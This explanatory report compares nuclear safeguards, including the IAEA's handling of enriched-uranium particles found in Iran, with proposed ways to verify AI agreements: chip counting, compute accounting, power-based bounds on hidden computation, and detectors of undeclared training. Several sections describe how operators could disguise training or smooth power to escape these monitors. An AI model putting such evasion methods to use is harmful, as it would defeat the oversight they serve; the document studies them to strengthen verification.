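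American national laboratories have tried to shorten the wait with machines that sample the air continuously. One draws in about 300 litres a minute and uses an electric field to pull particles onto a plate. In a test at Oak Ridge, it collected over 1,000 times as much uranium as settled on surfaces nearby. Another project aimed to measure enrichment at the plant by vaporising particles with a laser. Boyer and colleagues see such machines mainly as alarms. They may be less accurate than a laboratory, but inspectors could use them to decide when to take swipes and ask for an urgent analysis.

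### Highly enriched particles in Iran, 2003

Iran acknowledged in 2003 that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts. But it said it had developed centrifuges without using nuclear material there or anywhere else in Iran, and had tested them only by simulation. A standard safeguards agreement does not require a state to declare a workshop that only makes parts, so the IAEA (2003) appealed to Iran's stated policy of transparency when it asked to take swipes there.

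Swipe samples taken at Natanz in March and June 2003 contained HEU particles, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had declared no HEU, and said the particles had arrived on contaminated parts bought abroad. That October, contrary to its earlier account, it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye. Its explanation for the HEU could still be true, but Iran could also have enriched the uranium itself, or imported it and hidden it.

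If the parts had brought in the HEU, as Iran said, the IAEA should find similar particles wherever the parts had been and on other parts from the same supplier. To test this, inspectors took samples across Iran at places where Iran said workers had made, used or stored centrifuge components. In January 2004 they also visited workshops on military sites (IAEA 2004). They found particles of several types of uranium that were not in Iran's declared stock.

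Checking the supplier was slower because inspectors needed other governments' help. They took samples at several places in Pakistan. By March 2005 the IAEA said it had agreed with Pakistan on how to sample some old centrifuge components, but President Pervez Musharraf said his government had not yet decided, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*. On 21 May another state handed over some components. Goldschmidt (2005), then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, expected the analysis to take about two months. In December inspectors also sampled a centrifuge that another country had received from the smuggling network.

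Inspectors took swipes at places where the network had stored parts in the mid-1990s before shipping them to Iran, and found no nuclear material. This did not disprove Iran's explanation, because the buildings had since changed hands and been renovated, and the parts had mostly stayed in their original packing.

In early 2006, almost three years after the first swipes at Natanz, the IAEA judged that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the HEU. The LEU particles and some of the HEU particles still needed an explanation. The laboratories had measured the enrichment fairly quickly, but finding something to compare it with took most of the three years.

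### Particles of 83.7% at Fordow, 2023

By 2023 Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60% in two connected cascades at Fordow, so an HEU particle was no longer surprising in itself. On 16 January 2023, a few hours after an unannounced inspection, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected without telling the IAEA. Inspectors discovered the change during another unannounced inspection on 21 January, and the next day they took swipes at the point where the operator samples the product.

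The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, not far below weapons grade. The IAEA (2023) told Iran that this did not match its declaration and asked where the particles came from. Iran replied on 20 February, so the results had come back in less than a month. It suggested that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels" might have occurred when it began making 60% product in November 2022, or when it replaced a feed cylinder.

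Such a spike can occur when product leaves a cascade more slowly than usual, because the gas inside can then become more enriched than the operator intended. TimesLIVE's *IAEA report says pressing Iran on enrichment to near bomb grade* (2023) noted that spikes do occur and that this one could have been accidental, but called it relatively large.

On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. The uranium in it was still no more than 60% enriched. By mid-February the plant had made about 19 kilograms of UF6 at that level. Mixing in one kilogram at 83.7% would have raised the average to about 61.2%, which a laboratory would detect. Ten grams would have raised it by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to detect. The result was therefore evidence against substantial production into that cylinder, but it was consistent with a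 brief spike. It could not rule out that Iran had collected the more enriched gas in another container.

Iran supplied operating data at several meetings up to 19 March, and the IAEA compared them with its own measurements. On 30 March it wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. This did not confirm the explanation, since the data could also have fitted a different one. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow. To confirm that no uranium was missing, it needed the results of the plant's yearly physical inventory. Inspectors had checked the inventory around the start of May and were still evaluating the results when the agency reported on 31 May 2023.

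## Accounting for the computation in an AI data centre

Three properties of uranium make an inspector's job possible. Uranium is conserved, so whatever enters a plant either leaves it or is still there. Enrichment is a physical property of the product, so an inspector can measure it in a cylinder or a speck of dust. And physics roughly determines how much material a weapon needs, so the IAEA can keep its significant quantities the same as centrifuges improve. An inspector checking an AI agreement has to measure something else, ideally something with the same three properties.

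*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear governance for ideas about governing AI. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

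### Choosing something to count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) compares the resources that go into a large AI model by how narrowly each one serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. If a resource has few other uses, inspectors who track it have less reason to look into an operator's other business. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space. Water has countless other uses, and electricity has many, although a large data centre may have its own substation. High-end AI chips do well on both measures because they have few other uses and take up considerable space.

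Chips also come from very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. By comparison, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Chips are expensive, large models need thousands of them, and an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers.

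It is harder to determine what the chips have been doing. Sastry and colleagues liken a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, with data as the material that passes through. Computation then corresponds to separative work rather than to uranium. At an enrichment plant, an inspector can check two uranium balances and a rough balance of separative work. Only the rough balance has an equivalent in a data centre, which makes the inspector's job harder there.

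### Where computation differs from uranium

Unlike uranium, computation is not conserved. Once a chip has multiplied two numbers, the operation is over and the electricity has turned into heat. If a scale at an enrichment plant breaks for a month, inspectors can repair it and weigh the uranium that is there, but after a month with a broken meter at a data centre, they have only the operator's records of what the chips did.

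All this work produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, concedes that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel, because countries that obtained information about weapon designs have often failed to build a weapon.

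The file also doesn't show how many operations went into it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious counterpart in AI to environmental sampling. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, suggests that monitoring electrical power could fill this role. The likeness is weak, because a uranium particle keeps its enrichment for decades even if nobody monitored its production, while a record of electrical power exists only if a meter was running at the time.

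### Thresholds that lose their meaning

Governments have already used amounts of computation as legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that these rules relied on developers' own figures and neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them.

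These thresholds are less permanent than a significant quantity. As developers use more computation on each new model, more models exceed a fixed threshold, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European one to 10^26 for this reason. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a model of a given ability needs less computation each year and may fall below the threshold. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. A government would have to raise its threshold to cover only the largest models, but lower it to keep covering the same abilities.

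Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a limit on training does not cover those operations. Such a limit also needs a definition of when several runs count as one. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, a language model, could on paper be divided into 58 separate runs of 10^22.

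Shavit answers that society most needs warning of models near the frontier, and that these will probably keep needing very large training runs. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that limits on computation may affect when an ability becomes widely available but not whether it does. If they are right, a threshold becomes less useful every year even if inspectors verify it perfectly, and the parties to an agreement would have to keep renegotiating it.

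### Shavit's plan to inspect a sample of chips

The idea of using chips to check compliance with rules on training comes largely from Shavit's paper. It proposes that software built into each chip should occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The operator would store a transcript of each training run, including its data, its settings and some intermediate weights. An inspector could later check, without seeing the data, that the training recorded in the transcript produces weights with that fingerprint. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that an operator could not own more than it declared.

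The fingerprint partly makes up for what a file of weights lacks, because it ties a product to the work that made it. And as with uranium cylinders, the inspector can choose at random which chips to check. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run, and p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, the number of chips to check is approximately:

n ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

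An operator might have 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,030 of these chips, or 4%. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will save at least one in any 30-day period. That makes q about 3.8%. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection.

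Smaller runs are much harder to find. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, which ten such chips could perform in a year. To find ten chips among 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 a year. The guarantee also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run would look the same as one from a permitted run.

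Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could search ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes the logging software exists and operators cannot remove it without leaving signs of tampering. But when Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The chips can also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit had no straightforward way to tell this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

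Checking a sample also doesn't show how much computation took place in total. An inspector who finds no forbidden run in the sample has good evidence that there were no large ones on the monitored chips, but doesn't have an account of what all the chips did.

### Drawing up the balance

Baker and colleagues call such an account "compute accounting". The inspector works out how much the chips could have done and subtracts the work that the operator has declared and the inspector has verified. The operator must then show that the chips were idle for the rest:

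Capacity = number of chips × peak speed × time

Unexplained computation = capacity − declared work − idle capacity

This resembles the calculation of material unaccounted for, but it starts from what the equipment could do instead of from a measured quantity. For the 100,000 chips in the example, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, a year's capacity is 100,000 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds, or about 3.2 × 10^27 operations. If the operator declares 40% of that, 1.9 × 10^27 operations remain, enough in theory for about 19 training runs at the old US threshold of 10^26.

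Most of this remainder may come from chips that are in use but running below their peak speed. Chips rarely reach that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from their memory or from other chips. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%. For training, around 50% is common. An honest operator could therefore keep every chip busy on training all year and still leave about half the capacity unexplained.

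Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The simplest is to count the hours each chip was active and assume that the operator did the declared work efficiently. In the example, 10^26 operations take about 56 million of the year's 876 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, and 69 million at 40%. If the inspector assumes 50% and the operator managed only 40%, an honest operator will have 14 million chip-hours it cannot explain. If the error runs the other way, the inspector will attribute 14 million too many chip-hours to the declared work, enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than twice the European threshold.

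Baker and colleagues prefer that the inspector assume high efficiency, and suggest that experts could help an operator reach it. Such help would amount to giving the operator technology, even though the inspection regime is designed to keep technology from spreading.

An inspector could also estimate the number of operations from a physical measurement such as electrical power, but would then have to allow for repeated work. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results because that takes less memory than storing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who allows for no repetition will suspect this operator of hiding work. If the inspector accepts any amount of repetition, the operator could pass off almost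 any hidden work as repetition. Baker and colleagues suggest an agreed cap on the ratio of performed to declared operations. A ban on repetition would make training less efficient but would have little effect on inference, which normally repeats nothing.

The last option is a signature check, in which the inspector compares the pattern of a chip's power use with the pattern expected from its declared work. The check tests what kind of work the chip did, and only indirectly how much.

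A counter inside the chip would avoid much of this estimation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would issue a "receipt" for each chip's contribution to a result. The receipts for a model would add up to the total number of operations, and the inspector might learn only that the total was below a limit. One unsolved problem is that an operator could do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results as supposed training data. Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for debugging and did not make them to withstand an operator who wants to falsify them. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, which would take another four years to become widespread, so inspectors would have to measure from outside the chip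 until then.

### Estimating operations from energy

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter seems a natural way to count them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computation such a meter could rule out. They begin with the energy a chip uses over a period:

Energy = (cost per operation × number of operations) + overhead

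The overhead is the energy the chip uses regardless of what it is computing. The inspector knows only the total on the left. If the chip used 100 joules for computation at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, it performed 50 trillion operations. At 1 picojoule per operation, it would have performed 100 trillion with the same meter reading.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Most of this difference comes from the number format. A chip can represent a number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. The values of the numbers also change the energy used, by a factor of almost two. Where the chip stored the numbers in memory changed it by only about 4%, although they expect a larger effect in work that depends heavily on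 memory.

They then assumed that the inspector could at least confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. This narrowed its cost to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The overhead could be anywhere from about 60 to 101 watts. The most undeclared computation that the energy reading cannot exclude is then:

(range of cost per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead) / lowest cost of an undeclared operation

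The A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion operations a second. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion. Depending on the energy used per operation, it might draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, so the inspector is unsure about 143 watts. The overhead adds another 41 watts of uncertainty, for a total of 184. The lowest energy that Kimpson and colleagues can justify for an undeclared operation is 0.51 picojoules, and at that level 184 watts would be enough for about 361 trillion operations a second.

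That is 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity here is measured in 16-bit operations, and the A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. It is the maximum across all levels of declared work, because declaring less reduces the uncertainty about what that work required, and declaring more leaves the chip less time for anything else. The hidden-compute bound for an inspector who has only a meter and the number format is thus 1.16, so in the worst case the inspector cannot rule out undeclared work that exceeds the chip's declared capacity.

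The bound assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To see how much of the uncertainty is real, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy and contained the same declared work, but one of each pair also performed extra operations equal to 19% to 41% of the chip's capacity. An inspector with only an energy total could not have told the two apart. The true worst case for an A100 under these conditions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

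It could be higher if the operator can change the chip's clock speed, because the voltage and the energy per operation change with it. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on the computers they used, so their measurements cover only a narrow range of speeds. They also read the energy from a sensor inside the chip. An external meter would also count electricity lost in the power supply and used for cooling, which would make the overhead less certain.

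### How far other checks reduce the uncertainty

If the inspector can rerun the declared work on its own chips, it can measure how much energy that work uses, and the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34. Some uncertainty remains because the inspector's chips may not use exactly as much energy as the operator's. The measurements on different A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, and the 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

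Re-execution helps this much only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Without it, the bound stays at about 1. The chip could report its own clock speed, the operator could agree to keep it fixed, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use, so an inspector today could not count on lowering the bound even to 0.34.

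The inspector can lower the bound further by making an assumption about the undeclared work. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros by other numbers, which has no practical use. Two more realistic workloads, built from a layer of a trained language model, used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. If all undeclared work were of these two kinds, the bound would fall to 0.071. But the inspector cannot confirm this with the meter, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. If the inspector assumes only that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, as training a frontier model probably would, re-execution gives a bound of 0.23.

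Finally, a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot have the low overhead of one that has just been switched on. Accounting for this lowers the bound to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining bound comes from the overhead, and a trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could lower the bound to 0.030.

### The example data centre

The table applies these bounds, only as an illustration, to the data centre with 100,000 chips and a yearly capacity of 3.2 × 10^27 operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100, which is about a third as fast as the chips in the example, and they do not give a bound for a whole data centre, where many chips share power supplies and cooling.

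| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden-compute bound | Operations a year in the example | Equivalent runs of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10^27 | 37 |
| Also the cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 11 |
| Also that undeclared work resembles the two measured workloads | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.2 |
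| Also that the overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.9 |

Even with every condition in place, the inspector could not rule out a training run above the old US reporting threshold. The gap would also equal about 19 runs at the European threshold of 10^25. Measuring overhead directly would reduce the gap to 9.5 × 10^25, just under one run at the US threshold.

As with uranium, the problem gets worse as the facility gets larger. A bound of 5.9% would equal one run of 10^26 operations a year in a data centre with about 54,000 chips, and almost 19 such runs in one with a million chips. An inspector would need a bound of about 0.3% to exclude a single such run among a million chips.

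The expected uncertainty of a uranium balance at an enrichment plant is 0.2%, about a thirtieth of 5.9%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.2% is one standard deviation of the measurement errors, as a share of the uranium that passes through the plant, while 5.9% is a worst case, as a share of the computation the chips could do. But even three standard deviations would be only 0.6%. If inspectors could balance uranium no better than to 5.9%, they could not rule out the loss of about 2.2 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, or 30 significant quantities, from a plant that handled 38 tonnes a year. An accuracy of 0.2% in the data centre would leave about 6 × 10^24 operations unexplained, less than one run at either threshold.

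Adding up the balances of several years doesn't help detect hidden computation, although it eventually exposes a steady loss of uranium. The hidden-compute bound already assumes a perfect meter, and the computation left unexplained depends largely on the operator's choices. An operator could make the same choices every month, so twelve monthly balances would leave as much unexplained as one yearly balance.

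Uranium inspectors also have decades of shared experience with their instruments and published target values for measurement uncertainty, such as those in the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). An AI inspectorate would need similar figures for every chip model it encountered, at different clock speeds and with different cooling. Kimpson and colleagues have supplied such figures for one chip model, at nearly constant clock speeds.

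### What the operator gives away

An inspector needs the number of chips, the hours they ran and the operations in each declared job to draw up the account. These figures also let the inspector calculate the operator's utilisation, much as an inspector at an enrichment plant could divide separative work by the number of centrifuges. If an operator declares 10^26 operations in 56 million chip-hours, its utilisation is 50%, which a competitor would want to compare with its own. The size of the largest job would also show how much computation the operator is putting into its next model.

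Sastry and colleagues warn that even a visit to count chips might reveal other sensitive information. They think it would probably be unacceptable for one state to monitor the work on another's chips with current methods. Baker and colleagues propose that the meters stay disconnected from outside networks and that inspectors read them on site under the operator's supervision. The operator could take apart a random sample of them to check that they record only what they are meant to.

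A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the inspector would then have to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately would be more accurate, but it could mean altering thousands of servers and would probably show the inspector much more about how the operator divides up its work.

Baker and colleagues would have the analysis report as little as possible, ideally only whether the operator has complied. That would keep the operator's utilisation secret, but a "no" could mean either a hidden training run or inefficient software. To find out which, the inspector would have to ask for some of the details the operator wanted to protect.

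## Detecting undeclared AI training from electrical power

Kimpson and colleagues found that a data centre's total energy use sets only a loose limit on the amount of hidden computation. But power use also changes from moment to moment, and an inspector who records these changes may be able to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. This would be useful under an agreement that allows inference but restricts training.

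### Why training shows up on a meter

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results, and update the weights. Inference only requires running data through the model.

In a large training run, thousands of chips go through this cycle almost in step. They draw the most power while computing and much less while waiting for data from each other. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

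A chip training a model alone doesn't pause to communicate with other chips, but it still has to update the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits do less work and the chip briefly draws less current. An inspector can look for this dip on a single chip's power cable, or use a meter that covers the whole building to look for the communication pauses of chips training together.

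### Reading the chip's own sensors

The cheapest sensors to use are the ones already inside the chips. Nvidia's chips measure their own power, temperature, memory use and several other quantities, and software can collect these readings every second without slowing the work. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort work into training and everything else.

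The detector was right 98.2% of the time across all the recordings, which included disguised training, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training. In a data centre with 100,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. An inspector could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also took the operator's role. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on examples of them. The original classifier detected some disguises less than 10% of the time. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had been trained on. Detection was less reliable for disguises the classifier had never seen, averaging 43% and 87% for two families that they designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier. When training was spread over several chips,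 detection was above 99% despite the disguises. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much the disguises slowed the training.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives inspectors an advantage in the long run. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and so about three times as much energy. An operator can spread this energy over a longer time or train less, but cannot avoid using it. An inspector can use this difference to detect training only if they know how much text the chips processed, because a chip that trains on a little text can use as much energy as one that does inference on a lot.

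A more serious weakness is that software under the operator's control reads these sensors, so the operator could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware will protect the readings from the chip to the inspector, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that such hardware does not exist yet.

In one small experiment, Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the graphics chip's. During ordinary work, the two rose and fell together almost watt for watt. But some disguises kept the rest of the computer so busy that it drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. The plug measured this extra power, which the chip's readings did not include.

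### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the current in the chip's power cable. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the changing current, and they took about ten million readings a second in five-second recordings.

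The researchers made 930 power recordings of undisguised work. These covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. They always tested their classifier on models it had not learned from, and it sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and other work. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Training was easiest to recognise by its weight update.

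The equipment took readings much faster than it needed to. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, the accuracy was still about 95%. An inspector could therefore use a slower instrument, which would also record less about the operator's work.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. They trained a classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each disguise. The classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, and the hardest one 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the weight update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. However, they designed that test with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might still get past it.

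The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the study gives figures, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. An operator who needed 4,000 chips for an undisguised run would need about 5,600 to 13,000 to finish a disguised one in the same time, and an inspector who was also counting chips and their working hours would be more likely to notice.

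All the recordings came from one chip. In the inference recordings, the models read prompts but never generated text, which uses the chip quite differently. Inspectors would need access to every server they wanted to monitor, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to be on site continuously.

### A meter for the whole building

A single meter on a building's electricity supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. The team that calculated the hidden-compute bound examined this option in a second paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They used simulated power readings because data centre operators keep real ones private. Their model of training draws on published measurements and has a cycle of about one second, in which power falls by about 30% during communication, a much smaller drop than in *EasyRider*'s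 example. They had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against real readings.

The rhythm of a real training run is not perfectly regular, because overheating or a slow chip can lengthen the cycle for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. They cut a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies around one cycle per second. A computer then picks one frequency in each piece so as to get the highest possible score:

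score = (sum of the heights of the chosen frequencies − penalty for every change of frequency) / number of pieces

The height is the logarithm of the signal's strength at that frequency relative to the typical strength in the same piece. The rhythm of training changes gradually, so the computer can follow it with only small penalties. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, and the penalties for following it cancel most of the gain. An alarm sounds if the score is above a level that only 1% of the simulated inference recordings reach.

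This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm wandered widely. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it wandered moderately.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, so its readings hardly change. In the simulation, such a meter detected only 32% of runs. Operators' existing equipment may not be fast enough. At a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 chips, the monitoring system polls even critical electrical equipment only every few seconds (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*).

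Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 different settings, and detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of them. With the most effective disguise they found, training went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. An inspector who watches for a full day gets 288 such recordings. A test that combines them caught 87% of runs and raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The other 13% escaped for the whole day. Some runs had rhythms that the method nearly always missed, so extra recordings helped less than they would have if each had an independent chance of revealing the run. In that case, practically no run would have lasted a day undetected.

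That disguise made the training less efficient, although it did not slow the chips down. In an experiment with a small model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. If the 93% increase also held for a large model, a run of 10^26 operations would grow to about 1.9 × 10^26, which is about as much computation as the tightest energy account of the example data centre leaves unexplained.

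These results apply to a very large run. In the main tests, the training run accounted for 90% of the computing load behind the meter, and the smallest share tested was 20%. In the example data centre, a year-long run above the old US reporting threshold would occupy only about 4% of the chips. Inspectors could deal with this by placing meters further inside the building. The Meta site has 60 main switchboards, each supplying about 1,400 chips on average, so a run on 4,000 neighbouring chips would take up about three of them. Metering every switchboard would require 60 meters, far fewer than 83,000 probes.

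Power readings also don't show how much computation a training run will use in total. If an agreement allows small runs, the detectors will flag them too, so the method suits a site where all training is forbidden better than one with a limit on size. Even there, other loads can produce a similar rhythm in the power draw. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that trained no model, including regularly timed inference requests and the cycling of a power controller, and their detectors labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time.

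### When operators smooth their power for the grid

An honest operator may want to remove the power pulses that inspectors look for, because large swings in demand can destabilise the electricity grid and damage equipment. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues used software to keep the chips' power steadier during the pauses, which removed the pulses from training completely and reduced performance by less than 3%. *EasyRider* proposes to smooth the power with hardware in each rack, spreading changes that take milliseconds over thirty seconds or more.

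Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate smoothing strong enough to flatten the load, so their conclusion that hiding training is expensive doesn't apply to a site that already smooths its power this much. The operator of such a site could hide training from a building meter at almost no extra cost. If a battery does the smoothing, inspectors can put their meter between the battery and the chips, or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither measurement helps if software on the chips does the smoothing, because the chips then draw steady power. An agreement that relied on building meters would probably have to require operators to declare how they smooth their power and to use a method that leaves inspectors somewhere to detect training.

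### Looking for training or for undeclared work

These three studies all look for signs of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a well-funded operator could probably fool such a general test easily, and suggests a signature check instead. Inspectors would record the expected power pattern on the operator's own chips during approved work, and would not have to anticipate every disguise. The operator would have to make hidden training look like one particular kind of declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

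*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea with a coil on the power cable of one H200. Kimpson found no earlier test that used sensors outside the chip. The declared work consisted of a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the chip sitting idle. A program trained on five-second recordings of this work scored how unusual each new recording was. Kimpson set a threshold that only 5% of a separate set of declared-work recordings exceeded. An alarm started when three of five consecutive recordings scored above it.

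Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the main test day, 188 episodes of hidden training interrupted the chip's inference, each lasting between about five seconds and four minutes. The check found all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. For each of five ways of disguising training, it also flagged at least 99.9% of the training recordings, although it had not been given any examples of training.

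| Study | Sensor | Main result | Lowest detection of disguised training | Measured cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors, once a second | 98.2% accuracy on nine types of chip | 43% | None measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Coil on one chip's cable, ten million readings a second | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test | Training 28–69% slower |
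| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter, at least two readings a second | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day | 93% more computation |
| Kimpson | Coil on one chip's cable, 200,000 readings a second | All 188 hidden episodes found | 99.9% | None measured |

Kimpson's result, in the last row, looks the best, but the test was easier in some ways. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, while those in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings had between 4 and 21 billion. Kimpson's recordings also left out the kind of disguise that had worked best in both earlier studies of real chips, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this check.

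A classifier that learned from the same chip also found all 188 episodes, so the signature check's advantage is mainly that it needs no examples of training. This matters because a classifier can make mistakes on unfamiliar equipment. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One had learned only from undisguised work, and it completely missed one of three disguised runs. The other had also learned from disguises and caught all three, but it labelled all of the honest prompt-reading as training. An inspector could not have known in advance which mistake to expect. The evidence on how well classifiers work on unfamiliar equipment is mixed, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was more than 99% accurate on types of chip it had not learned from.

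### Failures that raise no alarm

The signature check depends entirely on the recordings of declared work, and it will usually treat any kind of declared work missing from them as suspicious. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong.

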